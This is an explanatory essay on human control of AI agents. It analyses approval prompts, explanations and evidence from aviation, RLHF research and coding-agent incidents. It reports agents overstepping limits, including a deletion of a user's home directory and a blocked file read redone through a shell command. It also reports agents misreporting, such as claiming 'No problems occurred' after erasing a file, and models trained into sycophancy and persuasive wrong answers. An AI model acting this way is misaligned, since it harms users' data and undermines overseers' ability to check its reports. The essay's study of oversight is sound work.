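# What Operators Need to Know to Control an AI System Rather Than Accept Its Proposals

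## What separates controlling a system from accepting its proposals

An operator is the person who can accept, change, refuse or stop what an AI system proposes or does while it is in use. Many people now make such choices dozens of times a day. For example, a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on a computer, asks before it deletes a file. A diagnostic tool marks a suspicious region on a scan and leaves the radiologist to confirm it. An operator can approve a proposal without any particular knowledge, but needs some to make the system do what they want. Researchers in safety engineering, psychology and computer security disagree about which knowledge matters most.

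### A command that needs an answer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Willison, 2025). `rm -rf` deletes every file and folder listed after it, including the folders' contents, without a confirmation prompt. The first three items here are project folders. The fourth, `~/`, means the user's home directory, which holds documents, photographs and settings.

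Suppose the agent shows this line to the operator and waits for a yes or no. The operator can say yes without understanding the line. To do more than agree, they have to know what the shorthand stands for, what the four places contain, whether copies exist elsewhere, and whether the job required touching anything outside the project. An operator who knows all this can remove the last item and let the rest run instead of refusing the whole line.

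Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found cases where the approval prompt did not show the danger. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, read the name as the home directory and deleted that instead. An explanation such as "removing the stray file ~" would have stated the purpose honestly but not helped the operator see the danger. In 31 of the reports, Zhong and colleagues count uninformative approval among the causes, meaning that the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an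 action may not be in the action.

### Proposals, control and three arrangements

A proposal is an action, plan or answer that the system suggests, and it takes effect if the operator accepts it or does not object. An operator controls the system if they can make outcomes follow their goals by choosing, changing or stopping its actions.

The literature does not use "control" and "oversight" consistently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, borrow a definition of control from research on company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and use "oversight" mostly for governance and review after the fact. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, written partly in response to the EU's legal duty of human oversight, use "oversight" for both monitoring a system and intervening in it, including halting a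 single output in real time. They differ less in substance than in vocabulary, since both groups call for a person who can see what is going on and act on it. Both also warn of set-ups that only appear to provide this, and Manheim and Homewood give the example of an employee whose job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made.

Operators usually work under one of three arrangements.

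- **The system acts after approval.** Claude Code worked this way by default, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds some such mechanism in 15 commercial systems, most of which ask about every single command or call. A few ask about larger units: the agent Devin presents a plan for approval and later the finished code.
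- **The system acts unless vetoed.** It announces an action and goes ahead after a set time if nobody objects. A mail agent that displays a drafted reply for one minute before sending it would be an example.
- **The system acts while a person watches.** The operator follows the work and can interrupt it. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a version of this for new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans, with an automated check that blocks actions it classes as risky.

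In practice, approval, veto and watching differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under approval, the system waits until the operator responds. Under veto, the action goes ahead unless the operator objects. Under watching, the action may be over before the operator reads about it, and the operator can then only try to undo it.

A single session can mix the arrangements. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, the default setting lets an agent edit files inside the user's project folders without asking, but the agent needs approval to write anywhere else in the home directory because such a write could alter its own permissions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) first drafted their survey of developers around a finer scale of five user roles, from operator to observer, but dropped the scale because people in the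 pilot found it hard to interpret.

The available answers matter as much as the timing. A yes-or-no prompt lets the operator stop an action but not change it. Some systems let people attach comments or modifications to their approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach behind it.

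### Four conditions for controlling a process

None of these arrangements guarantees control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the accident researcher Nancy Leveson uses control theory to explain what control requires. Whatever controls a process, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. A thermostat has all four: a set temperature, a switch for the heater, a rule about how heating changes the room, and a thermometer. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing on safety management with a focus on nuclear power, give the same list under other names (a preference function, controllability, a system model and observability). Both works draw on control theory, so their agreement shows that the list is standard in that field, not that they reached it independently.

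The process an operator has to control is the AI system and everything it can affect. The operator needs different information for each condition.

Supplying the *goal* is mostly the operator's job. In Leveson's scheme, the goal takes the form of constraints, or outcomes that must not occur, so the operator has to know both the wanted and the forbidden results precisely enough to check a proposal against them. An operator can check a proposal against "Delete nothing outside this folder," but "Clean up the project" is too vague. Displaying the system's own goal helps because the operator can compare it with the intended one.

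For the *way to act*, the operator has to know which responses are available, what each would set in motion, how long there is to respond, and whether the result can be reversed. Among the incidents whose aftermath Zhong and colleagues could establish, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. (People tend to post about disasters, so this is not an estimate of how often agents cause them.) A refusal must also stop the action itself, not just one way of doing it. In several of the reports, an agent that was blocked from reading a file with its built-in tool read it through a shell command instead.

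Leveson breaks the *model* into three parts: the relationships that must hold among the parts of the process, its current state, and the ways that state can change. In the deletion case, these are the rule that project work must not affect personal files, the current contents of the home directory, and the way the shell expands `~`. One accident she describes shows why this condition matters. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the car-deck doors were shut. He had a sensible goal and full command of the ship, but his model was wrong about the state of the doors.

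*Observation* keeps the operator's model of the system up to date. The operator needs to know the state of the files before answering, and needs a record of what changed afterwards. The agent's own messages are a weak source for this information. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

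Developers ask for much the same things without drawing on the theory. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Bounds are part of the goal, observability is Leveson's own term, and reversibility expands the operator's ability to act.

### What an explanation can contain

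"Explanation" covers any text or display that accompanies a proposal, and two explanations of equal length can share almost no content. Seven kinds of content recur in explanations, and the right-hand column gives an example of each for the deletion command, with invented details where the incident has none.

| Content | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the system is trying to bring about | Clear out unused packages |
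| Means | The steps, tools and permissions it intends to use | A forced deletion with the user's own rights |
| Reasons | Why it chose this step | The folders hold leftovers from an old build |
| Expected result | What will be different afterwards | Three folders and the home directory will be gone |
| Uncertainty | What may turn out otherwise, and what remains unchecked | Nobody has listed the contents of the last item |
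| Limits of the task | What the operator has allowed or ruled out, and which options remain | Changes inside the project only |
| Sources | Where the claims come from | A file listing, the user's instruction |

Even if the goal and reasons in this table were entirely true, the action could still delete every personal file. The expected result and the limits of the task are the entries that would have prompted the operator to refuse. However, the reliability of an expected result depends on where it came from. An agent that had added `~/` by mistake would probably have predicted the loss of only three folders, because the same mistake would have affected its prediction.

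Salerno and colleagues found that people's permission decisions depend on the scope and risk of an action, how well it fits the task, their familiarity with the agent, and the environment in which it runs. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as outputs and file changes, and were much less sure about data use and other background activity.

### Why acceptance and accuracy do not measure control

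Operators can accept a system's proposals more often, and make correct decisions more often, while their control over the system gets worse. These two rates are therefore not enough to judge the explanations that come with the proposals.

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without an explanation, the operator accepts 80 right proposals and 5 wrong ones. With an explanation, the operator accepts 88 right and 9 wrong. The difference shows in the error-catching rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the operator refuses or corrects, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of right proposals that the operator refuses.

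| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 85 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 85 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Error-catching rate | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| False-rejection rate | 10 of 90 (11%) | 2 of 90 (2%) |

Acceptance is up by twelve points and accuracy by four, but the operator now stops only one in ten errors, down from one in two. Persuasive explanations have this effect because they raise acceptance of both right and wrong proposals.

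The arithmetic behind the paradox is short. When 90% of proposals are right,

accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − false-rejection rate) + 0.1 × error-catching rate.

A change in the false-rejection rate therefore counts nine times as much as an equal change in the error-catching rate. Eight fewer false rejections outweigh four more missed errors. An operator who accepts all 100 proposals unread makes 90 correct decisions, more than in either column of the table, so the number of correct decisions can't be a measure of control.

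Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and an accepted error does *c* units. The operator's mistakes then do 10 + 5*c* units of harm without the explanation and 2 + 9*c* with it, so the explanation makes things worse when *c* is greater than 2. A needless refusal usually takes a minute and a second request to fix, so an accepted error that deletes a home directory is more than twice as harmful.

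The error-catching rate is also not enough on its own, since an operator who rejects everything scores 100%. That operator has no useful control because the work never gets done, and Leveson counts failing to give a required command as a form of unsafe control. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting errors from the more demanding standard of intervening on wrong outputs while relying on right ones. To meet that standard, an operator needs both a high error-catching rate and a low false-rejection rate.

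A high approval rate is weak evidence that operators control a system. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they review carefully and the agent rarely errs, or that they never read the prompts. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

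Anthropic published these figures to support its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The account of the experiment also gives no false-rejection rate for either the people or the check. Still, the experiment used proposals that the experimenters knew to be wrong, so it could measure how often people caught errors, which an acceptance rate alone cannot show.

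Other evidence suggests that the inattention isn't limited to paid testers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's remit.

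## How an explanation can win acceptance without informing the operator

Designers have long used explanations to win trust. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covers 217 studies of advice-giving systems, found in a 2016 search. It traces the practice back to the expert systems of earlier decades, which applied chains of rules to reach conclusions such as a medical diagnosis. It also notes that an explanation can help people decide better or persuade them to make a particular choice. An operator who wants control needs the first kind, but it is hard to tell the two apart from the text alone, because a persuasive explanation can also be true, relevant and well written.

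### A test for whether an explanation informs

Suppose a coding agent attaches the sentence "This removes leftover build files" to every deletion it proposes. The sentence accompanies both correct and incorrect deletions, so it gives the operator no reason to think a particular deletion is correct. A list of the files the command would delete would inform the operator, because a deletion is usually correct when the list contains only project folders and almost always wrong when it includes the user's photographs.

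The likelihood ratio puts a number on this difference:

likelihood ratio = (share of right proposals that come with the explanation) ÷ (share of wrong proposals that come with it).

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a proposal is right, given its explanation, are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the share of right proposals that come with that explanation divided by the share of wrong ones that do. If 90% of proposals are right, the odds start at 9 to 1. An explanation that accompanies 80% of right proposals and 20% of wrong ones has a ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%. An explanation that accompanies 80% of both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio below 1 is also informative because it lowers the odds, so a warning that appears mostly with wrong proposals is a good reason to refuse.

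The test only makes sense for things the operator can tell apart. When every proposal comes with an explanation, the presence of one has a ratio of 1, so only differences in content can inform the operator. Someone who doesn't know that `~/` stands for the home directory can't use a difference that depends on knowing this, so the same display can inform one operator and not another.

The likelihood ratio describes the explanation, whereas persuasion shows in the operator's behaviour. An explanation persuades if it raises acceptance of right and wrong proposals alike, as it did in the previous section's hypothetical set of 100 proposals. The operator's approval in that example is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Without the explanation, the operator was 1.8 times as likely to accept a right proposal as a wrong one, but with it only 1.1 times as likely. With the explanation, this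 operator's approval is almost no evidence that a proposal is right, which should worry a colleague who later trusts the code because a person signed it off.

### How true statements can persuade

An explanation can have a likelihood ratio well above 1 and still do nothing but win the operator's acceptance. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. She wants only a just verdict and minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

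The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation fully reveals who is guilty. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows exactly how the investigation works and that 70% of defendants are innocent.

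The same numbers apply to an operator who accepts any proposal with at least a 50% chance of being right. Of 100 proposals, 30 are right. The system marks all 30 as "well supported", along with 30 of the 70 wrong ones.

| What the system marks | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Every right proposal and three in seven wrong ones | 60 | 30 | 70 |
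| Right proposals only | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The mark has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so it carries information, but only enough to raise the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, the point at which the operator starts to accept. The operator makes 70 correct decisions, the same number as by refusing every proposal unread, so only whoever wanted the acceptances benefits.

An agent can win acceptance for a faulty program without saying anything false. "Well supported" might mean that the program passed two tests the agent chose. If all correct programs and three in seven faulty ones pass those tests, the agent can truthfully report a pass for each of them. More demanding tests, which nobody ran, would have exposed more of the faults.

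A stricter standard protects the operator to some extent. If the operator demands a 90% chance that a proposal is right, the system can mark only one in 21 of the wrong proposals as well supported. The operator then accepts about 33 of the 100 proposals, of which about 3 are wrong. But this protection depends on the operator knowing how the marking works, as the judge in the model does. An operator who takes "well supported" at face value would accept all 100 proposals if the system marked them all. Real operators are usually closer to this operator than to the judge.

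The model also assumes that somebody designs the evidence in advance to win acceptance. A company that picks whichever explanation style gets the most approvals fits this description, even if nobody there intends to mislead.

### Reasons without content

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge weighs every piece of evidence correctly, but people often don't, and an explanation can then win acceptance without containing any information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action*, ran three field experiments on whether people who comply with a request pay attention to what it means. In the best known, a stranger asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. The stranger gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush), and others an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody at a photocopier. The empty reason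 worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large.

An approval prompt may look like a small favour, because saying yes takes one click and any damage comes later. This extrapolates from experiments with strangers at a photocopier to operators at a screen, and those experiments cannot show whether the extrapolation holds.

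Researchers who study software have taken up the idea and call explanations "placebic" when they have the form of a justification but no useful content. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) use it in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* to interpret their results from a German hospital. They built a program that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan and tested it with 16 staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts. Each person judged six suggestions with a short explanation and six without, in varying order, while wearing eye-tracking glasses.

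When the advice came with explanations, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on it rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Eleven participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But they accepted almost as many of the six suggestions without explanations (4.44) as with them (4.50), and their confidence in their decisions was also similar (5.69 without and 5.75 with, on a seven-point scale).

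Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people took the explanation as reassurance and read it instead of checking the plan. The eye-tracking data fit this interpretation but do not prove it. The version with explanations had more text in the advice area, and the number of seconds people spent looking at each area did not reliably change. A study of 16 people could also miss a moderate effect on acceptance, and three participants overlooked the explanations altogether.

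The program works by lowering a penalty score for things like overstaffing and broken rest rules, and the explanation names the part of the score that the change improves most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". This accurately describes how the program arrived at the suggestion. However, the program makes every suggestion because it lowers the score, so bad suggestions come with the same kind of phrase as good ones. The phrase is therefore almost no evidence of whether a change is good (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Participants pointed out that colleagues have many personal wishes about their shifts, which the program did not take into account. A change that broke a promise to a nurse would still have come with "reduction of overstaffing" underneath.

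### Explanations that raised acceptance of wrong answers

The hospital study did not count good and bad suggestions separately, so it cannot show whether the explanations persuaded anyone in the sense used here. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) counted the two separately. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

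Bansal and colleagues chose the items so that the AI was right about as often as an unaided person, on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. On the reviews, an extra bonus started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

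Explanations did not raise accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people with the confidence score alone got 89% right, and people who also saw highlights for the AI's answer got 88%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations persuaded people to agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left average accuracy flat.

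The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot. Participants learned after each review whether their answer had been correct, so they may have noticed the mistakes early and stopped relying on the AI.

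Enough data is public to apply the likelihood-ratio test to the confidence score. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 42 and wrong on 8. Its confidence was above the median on 24 of the 42 right answers and on only 1 of the 8 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. People could therefore learn a good deal about when to trust the AI from the score alone. The highlights for the AI's answer came with every recommendation, right or wrong, and produced no measurable gain beyond the score.

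People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor indicator of whether it improved their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% rated the help useful when one of the researchers had chosen the highlighted phrases by hand, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence score. But these highlights did not significantly improve accuracy.

These results come from a text classifier of a kind that predates today's chat systems, and from untrained people judging reviews for small bonuses. Explanations don't always have this effect, and they can reduce overreliance when they make a wrong answer easier to spot. The study's lasting contribution is its method. Most earlier experiments had reported only that explanations raised people's accuracy, which persuasion also does whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

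Advice can also win acceptance by resembling what the operator would have done anyway. In simulator studies in the mid-2010s, Westin, Borst and Hilburn recorded how air traffic controllers kept aircraft apart. They later showed the same controllers either their own solution or a colleague's different solution to the same conflict, disguised as advice from a machine. Controllers accepted the advice more often when it matched their own approach. Both kinds of advice were workable, so a match was a poor guide to safety. A match may even make errors harder to catch, because a controller who has overlooked an aircraft will find nothing odd about advice that doesn't account for it.

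### Training that rewards convincing output

A language model can become persuasive without anyone designing it to be. Most developers tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The ratings depend on what a rater can notice in a few minutes, so a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a right one, and training makes the model produce more answers like it.

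*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged a model's work before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge the result. In the other, it wrote a short program, and 10 students had ten minutes to read, run and test it. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while performance on the tasks barely improved.

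The error-catching rate fell sharply. Wen and colleagues calculated it on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison was fair. (They report the opposite figure, the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct.)

| Task and source of reward | Error-catching rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
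| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests the evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test. On the story questions, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing.

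Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of the examples. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. After training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

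Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups, the story questions with general preferences, using a newer model, the full stories and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it does not fully explain why the original model became less accurate. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended limiting the information as realistic, because human evaluators often lack the time to read a long source.

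Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the human results in the table still stand as measurements of those particular models. The claims that ordinary training produces the effect by default, and that the effect would be this large, no longer stand. The objection is weaker for the programs, where the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The dispute leaves a narrower and more useful point, which is that training was likely to reward persuasion where neither the model nor its judge could consult the source. An operator who approves a summary of documents they have not opened is in much the same position as that judge.

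Research from 2025 and 2026 adds more theory than new measurement. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues mathematically that a small flaw in a reward can make a model jump to a quite different style of behaviour, and cites Wen and colleagues' results as a real-world example. The paper relies on the story questions with general preferences, the set-up that Chandna and colleagues failed to reproduce after their corrections, so it is not independent support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a slant in people's ratings carries over into the reward and then shifts the model's behaviour. Sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

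The evidence for sycophancy is broader. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in preference data from Anthropic that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after the model became excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues criticise the experiment but agree that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

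Sycophancy matters for operators because it produces proposals that match what they already believe, much like the controllers' own solutions. If an operator's instruction rests on the mistaken belief that a folder holds nothing of value, for example, a sycophantic agent is likely to propose deleting the folder and give a reason that confirms the mistake. The operator can then mistake the agent's agreement for an independent opinion.

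### Whether persuasion is harmless when the system is nearly always right

One could object that this matters little if the system is good enough. If 99 proposals in 100 are right, an explanation that makes people accept more proposals mostly makes them accept right ones. Some researchers consider persuasion a proper aim in certain settings. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an app that tries to convince people to eat more healthily.

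Some evidence supports the reply. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, but in all eight the AI alone did better still. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87.0%. They would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers, and a more persuasive explanation would have raised their score.

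However, a score of this kind ignores how much worse an accepted error can be than a needless refusal. As in the previous section, let an accepted error do *c* times the harm of a needless refusal. Let *r* be the share of proposals that are right, *g* the rise in acceptance of right proposals when people see the explanation, and *w* the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. The explanation then does more harm than good when

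*c* × (1 − *r*) × *w* > *r* × *g*.

The break-even value of *c* is therefore *r*/(1 − *r*) multiplied by *g*/*w*. We can roughly estimate *w*/*g* from the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study. The gains on 42 right answers and the losses on 8 wrong ones about cancelled out, so the explanation must have raised acceptance of a wrong answer roughly five times as much as acceptance of a right one (42 ÷ 8 = 5.25). People already accepted most right answers, so acceptance of those had little room to rise.

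| Share of proposals that are right | The explanation does net harm if an accepted error is worse than |
|---|---|
| 84% | 1 needless refusal |
| 90% | 1.7 needless refusals |
| 99% | 19 needless refusals |
| 99.9% | 190 needless refusals |

If a needless refusal wastes a minute of the operator's time, persuasion by a system that is right 99% of the time does net harm when the average accepted error wastes more than 19 minutes. At 99.9%, the limit is a little over three hours. A clumsy sentence in a draft email is well below both limits, and the deletion of a home directory with no backup is far above them. So the reply holds for low-stakes, reversible actions but fails for the ones where people most want an operator.

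These limits are only a guide, because they assume that the factor of five carries over from beer reviews to much more reliable systems. None of these studies tested that, and where the earlier ones reported the AI's accuracy, it never exceeded 87%. The factor could also be smaller if operators already miss most errors. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers late in a session refused only about 5% of the dangerous ones, and an explanation can't reduce such a low rate much further.

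The reply also treats the system's reliability as fixed and known. An agent that is right 99% of the time on routine work may do much worse with an unfamiliar tool or an ambiguous instruction, and its proposals will still come with persuasive explanations. Operators and developers learn of such a drop largely through refusals and corrections. If the explanations persuade operators to accept every proposal, the approval rate stays at 100% even when the system's accuracy falls from 99% to 80%.

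## The view that operators need the system's goals, plans and expected results

One remedy for uninformative explanations is to show operators what the system is trying to do, why it chose this approach, and what it expects to happen. Researchers who study people and machines call this transparency. An operator with this information should be able to notice that the system is departing from what they want before it does any harm. The argument developed in aviation, where accident investigators have recorded in detail what crews did and did not know.

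### What crews missed while the autopilot compensated

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, compared this accident with a flight on which the crew noticed the problem in time. The second officer was feeding all three engines from one fuel tank and noticed that the level in a different tank was falling. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and meanwhile saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring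 out of one wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the difference in weight.

Norman, a cognitive scientist, asks the reader to imagine two captains. One hands the aircraft to the autopilot, and the other hands it to a first officer who flies by hand. Both captains have given up the same amount of control. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it, while the autopilots of the time made the same correction without alerting the crew. Norman concludes that crews suffer from too little feedback, not from too much automation. He supports this with a 1979 crash that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the landing approach, but his silence did not alarm the first officer, whose calls he rarely answered anyway.

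Under Leveson's four conditions for control, these crews had a goal and the means to act, but they had lost track of the state of the process.

Norman admits that the correction was visible in the cockpit, because the autopilot moved the same wheel that the pilots used. He also took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident. Information that operators have to look for is therefore much less useful than information brought to their attention.

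A statement of the system's goal would not have helped the 747's crew either. They knew that the autopilot was holding the aircraft steady, and they wanted it to. They needed to know how large its correction had become and how soon it would reach its limit. The first concerns the system's means, and the second its expected result. Norman's cases therefore support displaying a system's plans and forecasts more than displaying its goals.

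Norman also explains why designers leave this information out. An automatic device works just as well without it, so the job looks finished once the device does what the customer asked for. He warns against filling the gap with alarms that each go off at a fixed threshold, and concedes that nobody yet knew how to give continual feedback without irritating people. (How much of a plan to show by default remains a design problem in its own right.)

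### Pilots surprised by the flight computer

By the early 1990s, pilots could enter a whole route into a flight management system, a computer that then controlled the aircraft's height, speed and direction. In a survey by Earl Wiener, about 55% of pilots with more than a year's experience on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, set out to learn what the surprises were. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied.

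In one of the reports, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots complied without changing the cruising height stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, it stayed level. Its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots by the time the pilots worked out why and started the descent themselves. The computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control and brought the aircraft to its maximum speed. A message such as "Descent will not start: stored cruising height is 31,000 feet" would have warned the crew while they could still fix the problem by entering the new height.

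Many of the other surprises also involved plans that pilots could not see. In 25 reports, pilots said they did not understand how the computer calculated its descent path, so they could not always anticipate or make sense of what it did. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had ordered, which could sharply alter the rate of climb or descent. In nine reports, a value entered on one page of the computer did not carry over to a related page. For example, a crew might reduce the cruising speed and then find the aircraft speeding up at the start of the descent because the descent page still held the old speed.

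Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the same aircraft in a simulator. The pilots soon mastered the standard procedures, but many did not fully understand how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal take-off but struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. In a third study, 20 experienced pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco that the researchers had filled with similar situations. These pilots also coped with standard tasks but had difficulty with unusual ones.

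Sarter and Woods group these difficulties under three questions that Wiener found pilots asked most often: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Pilots who cannot answer the first two will struggle with the third because they have nothing to base a prediction on.

The survey can't show how common the surprises were, since only 15% of the pilots replied and the questionnaire asked them to describe incidents. Seeing the system's plans also would not have prevented all of the surprises. Pilots sent 54 reports about the computer rejecting what they typed, mostly because the airline used three versions of the software with different input formats. Those pilots needed to know how to enter an instruction, and the error message "Invalid Entry" did not help them.

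Sarter and Woods also blame the surprises on weak feedback from displays, which better displays can correct, and on pilots' incomplete knowledge of how the system worked, which may require training. How much pilots' knowledge falls short varies greatly with the situation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions of aircraft automation. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% for the hardest event to 86% for the easiest, where displaying the reason would add little.

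### From pilots' questions to lists of content

Later researchers turned such questions into lists of what a display should contain. In one of the best known, from 2004, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See advised designers to show an automated system's purpose, process and performance. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) summarizes the three categories. Purpose covers what the system is for and the range of conditions it can handle, related to the user's own goals. Process covers how it works, in simplified form and with intermediate results an operator can follow. Performance is its past record. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means using the system when it deserves to be relied on and not otherwise.

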